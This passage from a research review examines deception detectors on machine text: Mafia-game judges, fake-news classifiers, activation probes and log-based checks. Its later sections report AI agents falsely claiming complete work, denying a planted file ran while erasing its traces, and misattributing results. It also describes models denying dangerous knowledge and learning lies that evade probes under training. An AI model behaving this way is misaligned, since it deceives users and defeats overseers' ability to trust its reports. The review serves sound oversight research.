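| Days 1–3 | 68.75% of 32 | 73.91% of 23 |
| Days 1–4 | 78.00% of 9 | 62.50% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52.27% of 111 | 58.62% of 87 |

If all 198 transcripts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.5227 × 0.4773 / 111 + 0.5862 × 0.4138 / 87) = 0.071

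or 7.1 points. The gap is therefore less than one standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-4o being 20 points harder to detect to its being 8 points easier.

The true uncertainty is larger because the transcripts are not independent. Kao and colleagues used each game up to four times, adding another day each time, so the 111 transcripts come from only 35 games and the 87 from 28. If the judge were either right on every transcript from a game or wrong on every one, the standard error would be 12.6 points. The correct value probably lies between that and 7.1, the standard error if the transcripts were independent. On day 1, when each game counts only once, the gap is 15 points with a standard error of 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.35 points, the researchers would need about 960 games of each kind, each used once.

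On day 4 the judge did better on GPT-4o's games than on human games, although the abstract describes the result as consistent across days. The judge succeeded in 7 of 9 GPT-4o games and 5 of 8 human games, which is weak evidence that GPT-4o was easier to catch that day. When the judge had to name both mafia, it again did better on human games overall (12.64% against 8.09%) but worse on day 4 (12.5% against 22%).

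Adjusting for chance reduces the gap further. Two players picked at random would include at least one mafia member in 37.77% of GPT-4o's games and 40.29% of the human games, which had slightly fewer players on average. The judge therefore beat chance by 14.5 points on GPT-4o and 18.3 points on people, a difference of under four points.

Even these chance levels may be too low for the human games. In the 44 games that Ibraheem and colleagues analysed, 72 of the 421 players never wrote a message, and 69 of those were bystanders. A judge that ignored silent players would typically choose among eight people, two of them mafia, and would find at least one mafia member by chance 46% of the time. The judge would then be only 12 points above chance on the human games. If all the GPT-4o players spoke, it would have done slightly better, relative to chance, on the GPT-4o games.

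The two sets of games may also have started differently. Yoo and Kim, who used the same human collection in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, say its games began at night, with a killing before the first discussion. Kao and colleagues' games began with a discussion. If so, the judge of a human game had one fewer suspect on day 1 and some evidence about the mafia's choices, which might explain part of the large gap on that day.

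Kao and colleagues considered whether the long transcripts had overwhelmed their judge. They argued that the extra text must have helped, because the judge became more accurate as it received more days. But each new day also adds votes and killings, which the judge cites in its written explanations. The rise in accuracy shows that later days contain useful clues. The judge could still have missed more of them in 29,500 words than it would have in 430.

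They also cite Yoo and Kim to say that accuracy improves with more information, but Yoo and Kim's results are mixed. GPT-4 found at least one mafia member in 80% of transcripts up to day 2, 75% of those up to day 3, and all four transcripts up to day 4. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 57% to 33% to 20% over the same cutoffs.

A direct test would be to limit GPT-4o's players to messages of about six words. Another would be to ask the judge a simple factual question about each transcript, such as who first accused a certain player. If the judge answered less accurately on GPT-4o's games, its trouble finding the mafia in those games could come from difficulty following the transcripts rather than from better lies.

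The choice of judge may affect detection more than the choice of players. Yoo and Kim's GPT-4 found at least one mafia in 80.65% of 31 human transcripts, none of which stopped at day 1. Kao and colleagues' judge scored 64% on human games from the same collection when day-1 transcripts were excluded. The two studies used different selections of games and different prompts, but the 16-point difference between their judges is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and human players.

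The study also has limited relevance to human-trained detectors. GPT-4-Turbo was prompted rather than trained on labelled human lies for this task, and it used votes and killings as well as wording. Kao and colleagues counted everything the mafia said as a lie, even if it was true, so the results measure how well a judge can guess roles in two quite different sets of games.

### Reporting checklist

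A report on how well a lie detector works on machine text should include:

- **Labels:** the definition of a lie, how the testers checked it, and the number of texts in each of the four cells.
- **Detector:** the texts used to train it, including any machine text and its labels, or the full prompt if the detector is a prompted model.
- **Error rates:** the share flagged in each cell, the threshold, and the separate texts used to choose it.
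- **Ranking:** the AUC for human lies against human truths and for machine lies against machine truths, with a separate result for each language model.
- **Effects:** the authorship effect among truths, the deception effect in machine text and the interaction, with the scale used for each.
- **Other differences:** anything besides honesty that varies between the cells, such as length, format, prompt, or whether the model paraphrased or composed the text.
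- **Uncertainty:** the number of prompts, games and models as well as texts, with errors clustered to match, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.
- **Chance:** the success rate of a guesser who uses only obvious facts, such as which players are dead or silent.
- **Choices:** every comparison the testers ran, including those left out of the main results.

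## Retrain the detector or use evidence other than wording

A tester whose detector fails these tests can change what the detector learns or look for evidence other than wording. Retraining should reduce false alarms on true statements written by machines without adding any on those written by people, so the tester has to score all four cells again afterwards.

### Add machine truths to the training data

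If a detector has learned to treat machine text as fake, the simplest repair is to train it on true machine text. Su and colleagues added true articles that ChatGPT had reworded to their training data and retrained all ten detectors. On GossipCop++, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy rose from 24.24% to 90.70% on the reworded true articles and from 77.97% to 84.46% on fake articles written by humans. The other nine detectors also improved on both.

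Su and colleagues do not report results on human truths or machine fakes after retraining, even in their appendix. Those results matter because a detector that had become more likely to flag any human writing as fake would also catch more human fakes. The follow-up by Su, Cardie and Nakov suggests that this may have happened. The table gives the share of GossipCop++ articles that RoBERTa-Large flagged as fake in each study.

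| Training data | Human truths | Reworded truths | Human fakes | Machine fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, machine text only among the fakes | 19% | 76% | 78% | 99.9% |
| First study, machine truths added | not reported | 9% | 84% | not reported |
| Follow-up, machine text only among the fakes | 19% | 81% | 75% | 99.8% |
| Follow-up, equal shares of all four groups | 33% | 13% | 84% | 99% |
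| Follow-up, human text only | 16% | 20% | 78% | 85% |

In the follow-up, training on machine truths had much the same effect on the two cells that the first study reports, but false alarms on human truths rose from 19% to 33%. All ten detectors caught more of the human fakes, by 5 to 11 points, and wrongly flagged more of the human truths, by 7 to 14 points. RoBERTa-Large's balanced accuracy on human articles fell from 78% to 75%, so it flagged more of them without getting better at telling true from fake. The first study may have avoided some of this, because it added machine truths to the human ones, while the follow-up replaced half of the human ones. The first study doesn't report the other two cells, so we can't tell whether retraining fixed its detectors.

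Training on equal shares of all four groups raised balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's articles to 93%, from 83% for the detector trained only on human text. On human articles, the detector trained only on human text did better (81% against 75%). Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human text when the detector will be used on the same kind of news it was trained on, because its accuracy is then more even across the four groups.

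For other kinds of news they recommend a mixture, because accuracy fell less between GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ with mixed training data. But a smaller fall doesn't always mean a better result. RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on human truths fell from 84% to 31% after human-only training and from 67% to 22% after balanced training. The second fall is smaller only because it started from a lower figure. After balanced training, the detector caught more of the fakes in PolitiFact++ but also flagged 78% of the true articles by people.

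A retrained detector can also fail on a new language model. If it was trained on true statements from ChatGPT, it may have learned that ChatGPT's style is acceptable, which doesn't help with a model that writes differently. To check, the tester leaves one model out of the training data, tests the detector on that model's true and false statements, and repeats this for each model. If the false-alarm rate is 10% for models in the training data and 40% for the one left out, the retraining works only for familiar models. Leaving out one genre at a time tests for the same problem with new kinds of text.

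The balance between truths and lies has to hold for each model separately. Suppose people and machines each wrote half of the truths and half of the lies, but GPT wrote 80% of the machine lies and 20% of the machine truths, with Llama writing the rest. Recognising GPT's style would then add log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, to the log-odds of a lie, even though knowing only that a machine wrote the text would not change them.

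A retrained detector can also use how the machine produced each text as a shortcut. ChatGPT reworded true articles but composed fake ones, so the detector may have learned to separate rewording from composition. One test is to have ChatGPT reword fake articles written by humans and compose true ones from a list of facts. If accuracy then collapses, the detector had learned to recognize which task produced each text.

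### Remove features or hide the author

Feature removal instead takes away what the detector could use to recognise a machine. When Su and colleagues kept only the features that didn't differ significantly between human and machine fakes, their logistic regression caught fewer machine fakes but flagged more human articles, both true and fake. Overall accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.9%, and a decision tree's accuracy fell by a similar amount.

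Which features to use depends on the texts. Average word length differed between human and machine fakes in GossipCop++ but not in PolitiFact++. So few features passed the test on PolitiFact++ that Su and colleagues also kept some that separated human fakes from human truths. Another model would probably lead to a different set of features. A tester can choose the features using one model and genre, then use a different model and genre to compare false-alarm rates on human and machine truths. If the rates differ again, the remaining features still reflect authorship.

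Fine-tuned language models have no list of features to delete, but their builders can try to hide the author during training. They attach a second classifier, called an adversary, which tries to identify the author from the detector's internal representation of each text. Training then adjusts that representation to minimise

error on the lie labels − λ × adversary's error on the author labels

so the detector benefits when the adversary fails. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the author.

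An adversary's failure to recover information is weak evidence that the information was removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used this method on tweets to hide the writer's race, estimated largely from dialect, while a classifier learned to predict sentiment. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance. But when the researchers trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations, it identified race 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. Without any attempt to hide race, the figure was 64.5%. Larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and higher values of λ all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information about race.

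A tester should therefore freeze the finished detector and repeat the earlier author check on its representations with newly trained classifiers. The test should include a model and a genre that were absent from the adversary's training data, because hiding ChatGPT's writing patterns in news stories may not hide another model's patterns in reviews.

Hiding the author can also cause errors if people and machines lie at different rates in the training data. Suppose 10% of the human texts and 50% of the machine texts are lies. A detector that can't distinguish the two kinds of author must flag the same share p of both. Its error rate is then at least |p − 0.1| on human text and |p − 0.5| on machine text, and these add up to at least 40 percentage points for any p. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a more general bound, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional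 Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the approach fundamentally flawed when the rates differ. Builders can avoid the problem by equalising the lie rates, or by hiding the author separately among truths and among lies.

Training on restyled copies, as SheepDog does, is a further option, though *FactGuard* (2025) still lists sensitivity to style as an unsolved problem.

### Use evidence other than wording

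If no repair works, the tester can look for evidence outside the text. The main options differ in what they require and how they can mislead.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sources | A checkable claim and a reliable record | Honest mistakes, gaps in the record, search tools that favour one kind of author |
| Answers in other contexts | Access to the same version of the model | Beliefs that change with the prompt, lies the model keeps up |
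| Logged actions | Complete logs that the model can't edit | Real actions that don't support the claimed result |
| Activations | The model's weights and, usually, labelled examples | Prompts, roles and phrases that tend to accompany lies |

**Outside sources.** Looking things up is an obvious improvement on judging style, and it helped the volunteer in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a procedure for checking encyclopedia articles written by a language model. A second model splits each article into as many as ten separate claims. The search for evidence uses only the name of the subject, so the article can't influence the results. The checker then separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the evidence doesn't address, which a true-or-false verdict would lump together.

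Automatic checking still makes many mistakes. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks whether scientific manuscripts represent their references correctly. On eight manuscripts, it found 91% of the relevant passages, but only 53% of the passages it returned were relevant. It chose the correct final verdict from four options 71% of the time.

Authorship can also affect which evidence the checker finds. Many search systems use a language model to rank documents, and some rank machine text above human text with the same content. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that this bias isn't built in. Before supervised training, one such system strongly favoured machine text on a collection of scientific claims and human text on a collection of general questions. Afterwards, it favoured machine text on both. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer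 LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to surface features that happen to correlate with relevance in the training data, much like the shortcuts that lie detectors learn. A tester can reword the sources without changing their content and see whether any verdicts change.

Even a perfect fact-checker would only find falsehoods. To call one a lie, the tester still needs evidence of what the model believed.

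**Answers in other contexts.** The belief check by Ren and colleagues can provide evidence other than wording. It is especially useful for statements about the model itself, because there is no outside record of what a model knows. For example, when a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, its denial looks exactly like an honest one. The tester has to ask the question in another form, such as a multiple-choice exam, and see whether the model gets it right.

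Some answers change for reasons unrelated to lying, so the tester also needs to know how often the model contradicts itself without pressure. If it does so on 8% of questions, a contradiction rate of 10% under pressure is hardly evidence of lying.

AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, leave logs of their actions that a tester can compare with their reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or a collection of proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so every task was feasible. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

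By that lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 runs were incomplete. The agent admitted the gap in 152 of these, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, or 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

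The measure is practical because it requires no judgement about intent, but this also means that a misleading report isn't necessarily a lie. The agent may have lost track of what it had read, or the report may leave something out without stating anything false. The test also still depends on wording, because a language model read each report to decide what it claimed. A tester should check a sample of those decisions by hand, including some about honest reports written in a confident tone.

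The logs must record events as they happen, since an agent can change what it leaves behind. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), coding agents unknowingly ran a planted file in 62 trials, and only 13 of their final reports mentioned the security problem. One agent claimed the file had never run, although independent logs showed 19 executions. In ten trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker the file had left, so inspecting the workspace afterwards would have been misleading.

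Even a complete log may not settle whether a claim is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the real client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The agent had run the test, but the test didn't support its claim.

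Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found the same problem in research papers by AI agents. They checked 256 numerical claims against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

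Their own checker also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. It certified 85 claims, of which human annotators could trace 78. It left most claims uncertified, but the annotators could trace more than half of those too, so treating every uncertified number as false would have mislabeled a lot of accurate reporting. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more genuine claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

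Probes that read a model's activations can in principle detect a lie whose wording is identical to an honest answer, but von Klinski and colleagues documented failures showing that these probes learn shortcuts too. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI, reports that existing deception probes often raised false alarms when a model was being openly sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant with limited knowledge, or translating someone else's deceptive line.

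*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording more strictly. It used the part of Liars' Bench in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916, because nearly all the lies were denials and most honest replies were not. A probe could therefore get a high score by detecting the wording of a denial.

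The researchers therefore looked at 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all used exactly the same sentence. Probes based on deceptive and honest role-play mostly did no better at telling these apart than a random direction in the activations. Another probe was built by comparing questions whose answers the model knew with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the lies from the identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. The two kinds of question also differed in topic and form, so the probe may have detected those differences as well as whether the model knew the answer.

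A detector can rank answers well on average and still have a low detection rate at a usable threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, all six of their detectors missed more than half of the lies on every model.

A tester can check a probe for style shortcuts much as they would check a text-based detector. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) has a model give both honest and deceptive answers in eight styles absent from the probe's training data, including pirate speech. If honest answers in pirate speech get higher deception scores than deceptive answers in plain language, the probe is responding to the style.

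### The cost of training on a faulty detector

A detector with a known authorship effect may still be useful for choosing which texts a person should read. Using it as a training signal is much riskier, because a model rewarded for low deception scores can get them by lying less or by phrasing its lies differently.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this choice in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe trained on DolusChat. In their simulation, replies the probe flagged went to reviewers who recognised lies, while the rest went to reviewers who tended to prefer a convincing lie to the truth. A model could therefore do best by telling lies the probe missed.

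The probe was accurate, with an AUC of about 0.99, but it depended partly on syntax. On one question that Cundy and Gleave examined in detail, the probe detected false answers in casual English, verse and Russian, scoring each above 0.99. A false answer that borrowed phrases common in truthful replies scored only 0.07.

Whether training produced honesty or evasion depended mainly on three conditions:

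- **Detection rate.** In the runs where the model tried out its own replies during training, a probe that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers. With a probe that caught 57%, the model lied in 93%, and nearly all of those lies got past the probe.
- **Exploration.** Models that learned only from a fixed set of replies had less opportunity to discover what the probe missed. They lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.
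- **Distance from an honest model.** With a detection rate of about 70%, lying fell towards zero when training kept the model close to an honest starting point. When training let it drift, about 90% of its replies were undetected lies.

In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that, at a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. But when the probe's training data didn't match the replies it had to classify, its false-alarm rate became too high for practical use.

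A human-trained detector applied to machine text has this kind of mismatch, and its accuracy is usually much lower to begin with. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.76 must flag 61% of truthful texts to catch 90% of deceptive ones.

Those false alarms would also affect the model if it were trained against the detector. If the detector treats hedging as a sign of lying and flagged replies lose reward, the model can improve its score by dropping "probably" from honest answers, and training would then make it sound more certain than it is.

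Cundy and Gleave also advise keeping a separate monitor that is not used in training. Checking the model's claims against sources or action logs could serve as that monitor when the task allows it. If a model's deception scores fall by half during training but the share of its claims that contradict the logs stays the same, the model has probably changed little besides its phrasing.
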